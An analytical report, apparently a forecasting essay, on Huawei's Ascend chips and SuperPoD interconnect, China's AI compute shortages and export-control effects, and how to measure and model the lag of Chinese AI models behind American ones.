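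Forecasts should not yet include the full-size SuperPoD. Tom's Hardware notes that the only one Huawei has shown in public had 1,024 chips, and that Huawei says the SuperPoD is in large-scale commercial use but hasn't said at what size. At 4-bit precision, those 1,024 chips reach about 2 exaFLOPS, less than the 2.5 exaFLOPS of one rack of 72 Rubin GPUs.

#### Why the speed of each link is misleading

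Huawei advertises bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second for each 950DT and 16 petabytes per second for the full SuperPoD. The per-chip figure adds both directions together, so a chip can send 1 terabyte per second. The SuperPoD figure multiplies the per-chip figure by 8,192 chips, which gives the total they could send and receive if nothing slowed the traffic on the way.

All 72 chips in an Nvidia rack can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Engineers call such a network non-blocking, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has one too. Huawei can't build one for 8,192 chips. Instead, it links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight such groups through another layer of switches. Data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested.

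The right measure is bisection bandwidth, the total rate at which the chips in one half of a system can send data to the other half when they all send at once. For the SuperPoD to be non-blocking, the 4,096 chips in one half would each have to send 1 terabyte per second, or about 4 petabytes per second in total. If the top layer of switches could carry only a quarter of that, each chip would get 0.25 terabytes per second, well below the CloudMatrix's 0.4. Huawei doesn't publish the real figure, so outsiders can't rank the SuperPoD against Nvidia's systems on bisection bandwidth.

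Nvidia's design also slows down between racks, where each chip's data transfer speed drops ninefold, to 0.1 terabytes per second. Even a congested SuperPoD might move data between distant chips faster than Nvidia's system moves it between racks.

#### Work that suits large groups of chips

A large group of chips works best when the chips exchange most of their data with near neighbours, or when their messages are so small that a fast link hardly helps. Messages can be that small in mixture-of-experts models. A developer can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip stores fewer of them and has more memory left for conversations. The chips then exchange many tiny messages for every token. Huawei claims that 96% of them are two bytes long.

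TecnoAndroid reports that DeepSeek spread V4.1-Flash's experts over 64 Ascend chips instead of 32 and improved its software at the same time, which raised each chip's output from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second. This result doesn't test the full SuperPoD, which has thousands of chips.

Pretraining is harder to arrange. Some ways of splitting a model require chips to exchange large intermediate results at every layer, so those chips have to be close together. The separate copies of the model must also combine their adjustments after every step, and a few slow links can delay them all. Huawei expects to lose some of the added speed in training. In his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), then Huawei's rotating chairman, said that the full SuperPoD would train models 17 times as fast as the CloudMatrix hardware. Its peak speed is 27 times as high, although part of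 that difference comes from comparing one system's 8-bit speed with the other's 16-bit speed.

#### Power, price and failures

Copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, according to Xu, so a system of this size needs optical links, which use more power, cost more and fail more often than copper. The full SuperPoD has 160 cabinets, 32 of which contain only communications equipment.

Huawei's next large system, the Atlas 960E, puts the optical parts beside the chips. It is due in the third quarter of 2027 with 4,096 chips, about a quarter of the 15,488 that Huawei planned in 2025 for its 960 SuperPoD. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 960* reports that the new optics should save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip, so the older optics must use even more than that. The extra electricity they need is a smaller problem in China than it would be in the United States, because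 China has plenty of electricity.

Failures are a bigger problem for training. Suppose that each chip, together with its links, fails once in five years.

| Chips in one training run | Time between failures |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44 hours |
| 10,000 | 4.4 hours |
| 160,000 | 16 minutes |

Developers save the model regularly and restart from the last saved copy after a failure. If each failure set a run back half an hour, the run on 10,000 chips would lose about 11% of its time, while the run on 160,000 would make no progress. The larger run would need spare chips and recovery within a minute or two. Nvidia's customers also face this problem, but 32,000 B200s supply as much computing power as 160,000 Ascend 950DTs and, at the same failure rate per chip, would fail only once every 82 minutes.

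Xu said that Huawei had made its optical links 100 times more reliable and that the system switches to another path so quickly that the running program is unaffected. If that is true in customers' data centres, link failures will matter much less than in this example. Huawei has published no failure rates from long training runs.

### CANN and CUDA

A chip needs software to turn a model into instructions, divide the work among its arithmetic units and move data to them in time. Nvidia's software is CUDA, a collection of compilers, tools and ready-made routines that AI developers have used and corrected for many years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is far less mature.

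Software can greatly affect a chip's performance. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia chips each produced 1,920 tokens per second with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. If software can make a nearly fivefold difference on Nvidia's well-understood hardware, a performance figure for Ascend chips means little unless we know how much work went into the software.

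Huawei has made the hardware easier to program. Its older chips apply one instruction to a whole block of numbers, which is efficient but awkward when the numbers need different treatment. The 950 can also run many small threads, each of which can take its own path through the code, as Nvidia's chips do under CUDA. Programmers still have to adapt programs written for CUDA, but with less redesign than before.

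Huawei also promised to make most of CANN open source by the end of 2025. DeepSeek has started to write some of the missing software itself, and on 30 September 2026 it released routines for calculation on the Ascend 950. The same day, TileLang, an open-source programming tool that works on several makers' chips, gained support for the 950. Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Huawei engineers work in DeepSeek's offices and use its suggestions when they design new chips. Exame also cautions that DeepSeek measured its communication routines on an experimental, hand-tuned setup, and that fast components don't prove a whole training run would be fast.

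The inference code DeepSeek released in December runs on both Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the Ascend 950. It leaves out the cache system and load balancing that a full online service needs (聯合新聞網, *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*). Other companies can save months of work by using the code, but they won't reproduce DeepSeek's results straight away.

Nvidia's software became the leader partly because demanding customers found its faults. Chinese developers now have a strong reason to do the same for Huawei's CANN software, since the new American rule leaves them fewer alternatives. I expect CANN to improve faster over the next two years than it has so far, and to improve first for mixture-of-experts inference, because its best customer is working on that.

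### The record of training on Ascend

Reports that a company "trained a model on Huawei chips" can refer to very different jobs. Inference can run on a few dozen chips, and if one fails, some users wait a little longer. Post-training often takes hundreds or thousands of chips for days or weeks, and when it uses reinforcement learning, much of the computation is inference. Pretraining a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working in sync for months.

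Ascend has passed the first of these tests. There is one good piece of evidence for post-training. A Huawei-led team claims to have post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to a Shenzhen government statement reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). The team adjusted all the model's weights, which is much more demanding than training a small add-on. But it started from a finished model, and at the rough failure rate above, 1,000 chips would have a failure only every two days.

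The record on pretraining is worse. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek later adapted V4 to run on Ascends, but for inference rather than training.

V5 is the next attempt, and the reports about it disagree.

| Date of report | What it says |
|---|---|
| October 2026 | DeepSeek wants to start training on the 950DT by the end of the year (The Information, via Exame) |
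| Early November | DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Ascends (STAR Market Daily, via TechNode), perhaps in 2027 (Li) |
| Late November | DeepSeek "has been training" V5 on Ascends (Wall Street Journal, via the Hindustan Times) |
| December | DeepSeek still relies on Nvidia clusters for training (TecnoAndroid) |

The middle two rows come from TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026), and the Hindustan Times, all of which rely on unnamed sources. These reports are easiest to reconcile if DeepSeek has begun test runs or an early stage of V5 on Ascends and will do most of the pretraining in 2027. That would fit Huawei's own statements that training tests on the 950DT gave "good results" and that it expects many Chinese developers to start training on the chip next year.

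Even after V5 is finished, the question could remain open if DeepSeek says only that it used Ascends. DeepSeek could settle it by reporting the chip-hours used on each type of chip, separately for pretraining and post-training.

Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, has also been working with Huawei to build systems around Ascend chips, according to the American broadcaster VOA. But VOA also cites a Reuters report that the limits on rented chips could delay Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, into 2027. If Zhipu could already pretrain its best models on Ascends alone, losing rented Nvidia chips should not delay it this much, unless it can't get enough Ascends.

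#### What a successful run would take

The earlier training-run arithmetic also applies to the 950DT. Halving its 8-bit speed gives a 16-bit peak of roughly 500 teraFLOPS. Pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7e24 operations.

| Run | At 25% utilisation of peak speed | At 40% |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro's pretraining, on 10,000 chips | 90 days | 56 days |
| 5e26 operations, on 160,000 chips | 289 days | 181 days |

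DeepSeek's planned cluster in Inner Mongolia would have 160,000 chips, so peak speed is no obstacle to pretraining another V4-Pro on Ascends, and 10,000 chips is a small part of Huawei's output. A run of 5e26 operations would need the entire cluster for at least half a year, with fast links between all of its chips. At the failure rate assumed earlier, failures would interrupt the run about every 16 minutes. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain such long runs.

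Until someone publishes a successful pretraining run on Ascends, a forecast should value the chips differently for pretraining and inference. If an Ascend 950DT reaches 25% utilisation in pretraining and an H100 reaches 40%, the 950DT is worth about 0.3 H100e. The 25% is an assumption, since no developer has disclosed the real figure. For inference of the kind DeepSeek runs, the 950DT is worth closer to 0.8 or 0.9 H100e. Because of this almost threefold difference, how Chinese companies use their Ascends matters about as much as a large change in how many they get.

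### Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon

T-Head, Alibaba's chip-design unit, mainly supplies Alibaba's own data centres, while Cambricon is an independent company that sells to others. Both are increasing production. But the chips that Huawei's Chinese rivals had sold by April were, on average, much weaker than Huawei's Ascends. Based on ChinaTalk's count, they averaged 0.17 H100e per chip, against 0.56 for Huawei's.

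These companies can still take over a good deal of inference, and Alibaba has the advantage of designing both its chips and its Qwen models. There is less evidence that they can replace Nvidia for large-scale pretraining than that Huawei can. Triolo says that Alibaba relies more heavily than other Chinese developers on foreign data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. This suggests that T-Head cannot yet meet Alibaba's needs.

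### LogicFolding

SMIC can't shrink transistors much further without better machines, so Huawei plans to stack transistors of the same size. Its technique, LogicFolding, splits a circuit between two logic dies and joins the dies face to face through dense copper pads. Some signals then travel a very short distance vertically instead of crossing the die, which saves time and power.

Huawei's first folded product is a phone processor from 2026. Huawei reports that it has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of chip area than its 2025 predecessor, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher top clock speed. By 2031, Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm-class process, or 400 million transistors per square millimetre. Two layers at the 2025 density of 155 million would give only 310 million, so Huawei will need a third layer, denser layers or both.

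Later versions might put memory on top of the logic. At present, data enters and leaves a die through its edges. Doubling the width of a die quadruples its area but only doubles its edge, so the number of arithmetic units grows faster than the number of connections that feed them. Memory bonded over the whole surface would avoid that limit.

Folding a large AI chip is much harder than folding a phone processor. A phone processor uses perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend uses hundreds, and the heat from one layer has to escape through or around the other. Folding also increases the losses from defects, because both dies in a pair have to work. If 70% of small phone dies work and Huawei bonds them without testing, 49% of the pairs will work. At the same defect density, 35% of dies the size of the Ascend 950's would work, but only 12% of pairs would. For the largest possible dies, about 1% of pairs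 would work. Some bonding machines can select dies that have passed a test, which avoids much of this waste, but half of a circuit is difficult to test on its own.

China has better prospects here than in lithography. It has a large chip-packaging industry, the Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses this kind of bonding, and American controls don't cover most of the bonding tools. But Epoch AI infers from Huawei's plans that the first folded Ascend will be the 990, in 2030, after several generations of phone chips. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* reports that the 970 and 980 will use a "new Tao architecture". This probably refers to "Tau Scaling", Huawei's name for its whole effort to cut the time spent moving and processing data, so it doesn't show that either chip is folded.

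Nvidia expects to stack logic sooner, in its 2028 Feynman chips, using a 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI estimates that these chips will have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 137 million for the Ascend 970 of the same year.

A folded chip also uses about twice as much silicon for the same area. If SMIC's wafer supply limits Huawei in 2030, LogicFolding would give it fewer but stronger chips, and total computing power would rise only modestly, from the higher clock speed and lower power use. The stronger chips would help most in pretraining, where using fewer chips would mean fewer links and failures.

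## Measuring how far Chinese models are behind and what shortages have done to them

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. Estimates of how far it trailed the best American models ranged from about two months to about eight. The estimates relied on different tests, and the lag in months depends heavily on which tests are used. If a chip shortage set Chinese developers back by three months, that delay would be smaller than the range of these estimates.

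### Turning scores into months

DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score on 16 April, so the lag was seven and a half months.

That figure is imprecise because V3.2's score has an uncertainty range of 141.0 to 147.2. American models had reached the bottom of that range by December 2024 and the top by July 2025, so the lag could have been between about 5 and 11.5 months.

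We can also estimate the lag from the gap in points. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. When V3.2 came out, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points, which was 9.4 more than V3.2. At 14 points a year, that gap is eight months of progress.

The two methods don't always agree this well. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (models that anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At the usual rate of progress, 8 points would take almost seven months. Part of the difference is probably because scores rise in jumps. The first model to reach a given score usually overshoots it, so the trend line passes that score earlier than any model does.

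The lag also grows each day between Chinese releases. Suppose a developer releases a model every 6 months, and each is 6 months behind on release day. Its lag then rises from 6 to 12 months before each new release and averages 9. If it released only one model a year, the lag would rise from 6 to 18 months and average 12. Most published figures give the lag on release day, when it is smallest.

### Why the same model gets different results

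The estimate that V4 Pro is eight months behind comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the American government. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks and found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that it trailed the leaders by three to six months, according to AI Central's *A week of new models*.

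Some of CAISI's results show how much depends on the test:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

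On the first two tests, all three models are so close to the maximum that a large difference in ability could hardly show.

CAISI combines its tests the way an examiner might combine questions of different difficulty:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, on a scale where 200 more points of ability triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 Pro has 800. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

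CAISI belongs to the same department that runs the export controls, which could give it a reason to choose tests that make Chinese models look weak, but it committed to its list of tests in advance. It also ran V4 Pro on Nvidia chips it rented and reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the model's low scores elsewhere.

Independent evidence also supports a longer lag on private tests, whose questions developers can't see. *How far behind are open models* (2026), by the Norwegian researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle and others, used about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks to measure how long after the first closed model an open one reached each score threshold. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese developers may be unintentionally teaching to the test, according to Hindustan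 Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

American developers also tune their models to benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes the practice as standard across the industry and reports that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. Chinese developers have an extra reason to do it, because high scores help them raise money. Private tests can make open models look worse than they are, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run the models through outside hosting companies, which may have installed them incorrectly.

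A model can also be strong at one kind of work and weak at another. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Across 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. It also beat both at designing web pages in a comparison reported in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But when British and American government testers gave it a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

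#### Open models, release dates and new scoring

Many published figures compare open models with closed ones, which only roughly matches a comparison of China with the United States, because Alibaba keeps some of its best Qwen models closed and OpenAI has released an open one. This has made little difference in practice. When Tveit Ihle and his co-authors counted only Chinese open models, they got nearly the same results back to July 2024.

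Release dates are harder to correct for because companies hold finished models back for different lengths of time. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access to only about forty partners. CAISI compared publicly released models, so its estimate of an eight-month lag excluded Mythos Preview. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of cybersecurity risks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If American companies held models back for three months longer than Chinese ones, a six-month lag between releases would mean a nine-month lag between finished models.

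A change in scoring can make a lag seem to change suddenly. In August 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both had 60 points on the Intelligence Index of the research firm Artificial Analysis, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had 63. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in between, which probably explains why Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 13 points lower than the K3 it replaced. The index now gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The gap may well have widened in the autumn, but the move from 3 points to 18 doesn't show by how much.

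Percentages are even less useful for measuring the gap. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Two months later, Bloomberg Intelligence reported a "record-low" gap of 6%, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. A small percentage gap can represent many months of progress if scores are bunched near the top of the scale.

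### The current figures

| Measured by | Compared | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models | General | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open and closed models | General | 4 on average |
| Tveit Ihle and others, spring 2026 | Open and closed models | General, private tests | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | General, some private tests | about 8 |
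| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Open and closed models | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The last of these figures comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which covers only cyber skills. It compares GLM-5.3 with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, so it doesn't measure the gap with Claude Opus 5.5 in particular. Tom's Hardware nevertheless presents it as a gap in general intelligence between those two models.

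The British institute's range comes from two kinds of test. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that on 70 separate hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack on its own, the lag was about seven months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the institute considers the second result weaker because it rests on fewer tests. Forecasters still shouldn't dismiss that result, because customers increasingly pay for long, independent work.

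### Has the lag grown since 2024?

The lag can seem to have shrunk or grown, depending on whether the comparison starts in December 2024 or January 2025. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb reports that, by the old Artificial Analysis scores, DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind when it came out in December 2024, and the best open models of mid-2026 were only 2 to 3.5 months behind. Tveit Ihle and his co-authors found that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and had grown since. The difference comes from one exceptional model, R1, which DeepSeek released that month, less than four weeks after V3. R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview just 4.3 months after o1-preview came out.

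CAISI also claimed in May that Chinese models were losing ground, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI's data ended before the year's strongest Chinese releases: GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. These clearly narrowed the gap. In cyber, the British institute now measures a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. K3 failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit tests, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that favours tighter controls, though this finding is favourable to the Chinese model.

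American developers then pulled ahead again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 points on Epoch AI's index, above the earlier trend.

The lag is probably shorter than it was in most of 2024 and longer than it was in January 2025. For early December 2026, a reasonable estimate is 8 months on broad tests that developers can't train for, with anything from 5 to 11 plausible. This estimate is based mainly on private-test results from the spring. The summer's Chinese releases suggest a shorter lag and the autumn's American releases a longer one, but no good measurement includes both yet.

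### Signs that Chinese developers are short of chips

We can't measure the effect of the chip shortage from the lag alone, because nobody knows what DeepSeek or Moonshot would have built with more chips. The companies' statements and actions are more direct evidence.

The clearest early sign of a shortage came a few days after Moonshot launched Kimi K2 in July 2025, when the company posted on X, "We've heard your feedback—Kimi K2 is SLOOOOOOOOOOOOW". Mint reported at the time that slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections were becoming common at Chinese AI companies, which had lost access to Nvidia's H20 that April. Moonshot's post is first-hand evidence that it had too little capacity for its users. It doesn't prove that export controls were the reason, because a sudden rush of users can also overwhelm a company with plenty of chips.

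The Information reported that DeepSeek delayed a model around the same time to avoid similar problems, but this evidence is second-hand, relayed by Mint. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips may explain the delay instead, or both explanations could be true.

Open releases reduced the effect of the chip shortages on users. Anyone with suitable chips could run Kimi K2 or DeepSeek-V3, so American hosting companies could serve customers the developers couldn't. This helped the models spread, but the hosts kept much of the revenue that would otherwise have paid for more research.

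In November 2026 executives from Tencent and Alibaba told investors that Chinese developers would increasingly have to rely on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has also said that the company is training its next generation of Qwen models on its own chips. The executives know the facts and spoke on the record, but their statements are weak evidence of how bad the shortage is. Alibaba makes chips and wants to sell computing services that run on them, and both companies have good reason to support Beijing's policy of buying Chinese. It is also unclear from Wu's statement how much of the training uses Alibaba's chips.

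Data centres in Asia now have more capacity than they can rent out, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. If operators have idle chips while Chinese developers are looking for them, the November rule on rented chips is already having an effect, months before the February deadline for existing rentals. The unused capacity is better evidence than accounts from anonymous employees, whose companies might want to exaggerate or hide their problems.

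In 2025 the complaints were mostly about serving customers, but now they are mostly about training. This fits the record of Ascend chips, which have done better at inference than at pretraining.

### Why GLM-5.5 is late

Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 and missed the date. The new American rule on rented chips is an unlikely cause, because a company planning to release a large model in November would normally have done most of the pretraining well before then, and existing rentals can continue until February.

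An unnamed source gave Reuters another cause for the delay to GLM-5.5, saying it was "partly" due to American companies getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The source said Z.ai had still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new rule could delay it further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

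The word "partly" allows for other causes. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind its predecessor, GLM-5.4. Training runs of that size often go wrong for reasons unrelated to US policy. They also need far more compute, so a shortage that began before November could have slowed the project. Z.ai hasn't commented.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training, and so the smaller updates between flagship models, while limits on rented chips mainly affect the pretraining of new flagships. The report about GLM-5.5 doesn't fit this distinction neatly, since GLM-5.5 is a flagship. But a flagship also needs post-training before release, and Z.ai may have got stuck at that stage.

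If Chan is right, trouble with distillation should already be visible in weaker or later updates, while the loss of rented clusters should appear mostly in 2027, when developers would have released the models they now cannot start. Blaming the rule for every Chinese delay in late 2026 would overestimate its effect so far and could lead people to miss the larger effect later.

### Which developers are most exposed

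Moonshot would probably be hurt the most by losing access to foreign computing. It rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers, a person who knows its operations told Reuters. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The person said Moonshot expects this six-month interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to foreign computing, because Chinese data centres couldn't make up the difference. Its next flagship, K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027 instead of in January.

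This estimate comes from an anonymous source and assumes a complete cut-off. A partial one is more likely, and Moonshot is already looking for alternatives. It has stepped up efforts to rent chips in Europe, though the rule applies there too, and it plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. It reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia. That sum would have rented about 1,900 B200s at the price per chip that Tencent paid in Japan, more than five times the rule's threshold.

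Large companies are generally safer, but size isn't a reliable guide.

| Developer | Where it gets computing power | What could hurt it most |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Rents, mostly abroad | Losing foreign clusters |
| Z.ai | Nvidia chips, plus systems built with Huawei | Losing rented chips and access to data for distillation |
| DeepSeek | Nvidia clusters for training, Ascends for inference | Ascends failing at pretraining |
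| Alibaba | Its own data centres and chips, plus foreign clusters | Losing foreign clusters before its own chips are ready |
| ByteDance | Probably the largest Chinese renter abroad | Refused licences for its largest sites |

Alibaba relies so heavily on foreign data centres that it could at first suffer almost as much as Moonshot. But it owns a large cloud business and can move chips from customers to training if it has to. It can also withstand a delay better than a start-up, which may lose users and investors if its next flagship model is six months late, and then have less money for the model after that.

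A delay at one developer doesn't necessarily lengthen China's lag, because the lag depends on the best Chinese model, whoever makes it. DeepSeek had the best one in April 2026, Z.ai in June and Moonshot in July. If GLM-5.5 slips to March but DeepSeek releases a better model in February, Z.ai's delay will hardly affect the lag. The new rule is more serious than ordinary delays because it affects several of the leading developers at once. DeepSeek is the most likely to escape its effects, if it can train V5 on Huawei's chips.

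## Converting a compute gap into a capability gap

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, yet the best Chinese models are only around eight months behind. The capability gap can be this small because matching a result is easier than reaching it first. Each year, better methods reduce the compute needed to repeat a known result, and the follower's own supply of compute grows.

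### A formula for the lag

Suppose a leading developer reaches some level of ability today with a training run of a certain size. Three numbers determine when a developer with less compute can reach the same level:

- **R** is how many times more training compute the leader has.
- **h** is the factor by which both developers' training compute grows each year.
- **e** is the factor by which the compute needed to repeat a known result falls each year. (It has nothing to do with the mathematical constant e.)

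After t years, the follower's compute has grown by h^t and the cost of the run has fallen by e^t. The follower catches up with today's result when those two changes together make up for its disadvantage, so (h × e)^t = R. Solving for t gives:

lag in years = ln R ÷ ln(h × e)

For example, suppose the leader's run takes 100 units of compute when the follower has 10. If h is 5 and e is 3, then after about 10 months the follower has 39 units, the amount then needed to repeat the run.

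The most compute-intensive models have used about five times more training compute each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). With h = 5, the formula gives these lags in months:

| Leader's advantage (R) | e = 3 | e = 10 | e = 16 | e = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 25 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 100 | 20 | 14 | 13 | 10 |

These are illustrations, but they show why a large compute shortage can produce a lag of months. The lag is proportional to the logarithm of R, so raising R from 10 to 100 only doubles it.

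The formula fits the measured lag, but that is weak evidence for it, because the plausible range for the lag is so wide that almost any estimate of e would fit. With R = 16 and h = 5, a lag of 8 months requires e to be about 13, which is within the range of published estimates. A lag of 11 months would require an e of 4, and a lag of 5 months an e of 155.

The growth rate of 5 is also uncertain. Total computing capacity has been growing only about 2.6-fold a year, so developers can't keep increasing the compute in their largest runs fivefold a year for long without giving those runs a bigger share of their chips. If h fell to 2.6 for both sides, the lag at R = 16 and e = 10 would lengthen from 8.5 to 10 months, though each month would bring less progress.

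### What happens if the compute gap widens

The weakest assumption is that R stays constant, which is true only if Chinese developers' training compute grows as fast as American developers'. If it grows more slowly, R increases every year, and the Chinese growth rate should replace h in the formula. This table starts from R = 16, with American training compute growing fivefold a year and e = 10.

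| Yearly growth of Chinese training compute | Lag behind results reached today | Behind results reached in one year | Behind results reached in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 8.5 months | 8.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 2.5-fold | 10 months | 13 months | 15 months |
| None | 14 months | 23 months | 31 months |

If Chinese developers' compute grows half as fast as the leaders', they fall another two to three months behind each year. If it doesn't grow at all, they would fall more than eight months further behind each year, though they would still eventually reach every result as the compute needed for it fell. An eight-month lag today could therefore lead to very different lags in 2028.

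Past results can't settle which row applies, because a widening gap would show up in Chinese models only after a delay.

### How fast known results get cheaper

*The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of e from 3 to 60. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that favours strict limits on AI. For each level of ability, it measured how quickly the smallest amount of training compute used to reach that level fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

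That is almost exactly the quantity the formula needs, but each trend line is based on only a few models, so the method can produce very inaccurate estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which used a similar method as a check, gives an example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A trend line drawn through those two models would imply a fivefold gain in compute efficiency every month, or 244 million-fold a year.

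Statistical models, which fit one curve to many AI models at once, give lower figures.

| Estimate | Central value of e | Range | Lag at R = 16, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (pretraining only) | 3 | 1.5–64 | 12 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 | 2–50 | 10 months |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, author's best guess | 10 | 2–50 | 8.5 months |
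| MIRI, forecast for the following year | 20 | 2–200 | 7 months |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses a range of 2 to 6, taken from a 2024 study. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, before reasoning models, so their estimate of 3 is probably too low for today. MIRI's estimate is probably too high, because newer models are better tuned to the benchmarks that define each level. A sensible middle value for e is about 10. Varying e from 3 to 20, the full range of central estimates, changes the lag by only five months.

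A simple comparison also supports several-fold gains. The open model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a general knowledge test, although both were trained with the same amount of compute. Epoch AI calculates that this implies an e of 2 to 5.

New model designs explain only part of the efficiency gain known as "algorithmic progress". At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and the two designs don't differ nearly enough to explain that. Epoch AI thinks better training data explains much of the rest. Developers now filter text heavily, buy examples written by experts and use models to generate more. Surge AI, one company that sells such data, had more than $1 billion in revenue.

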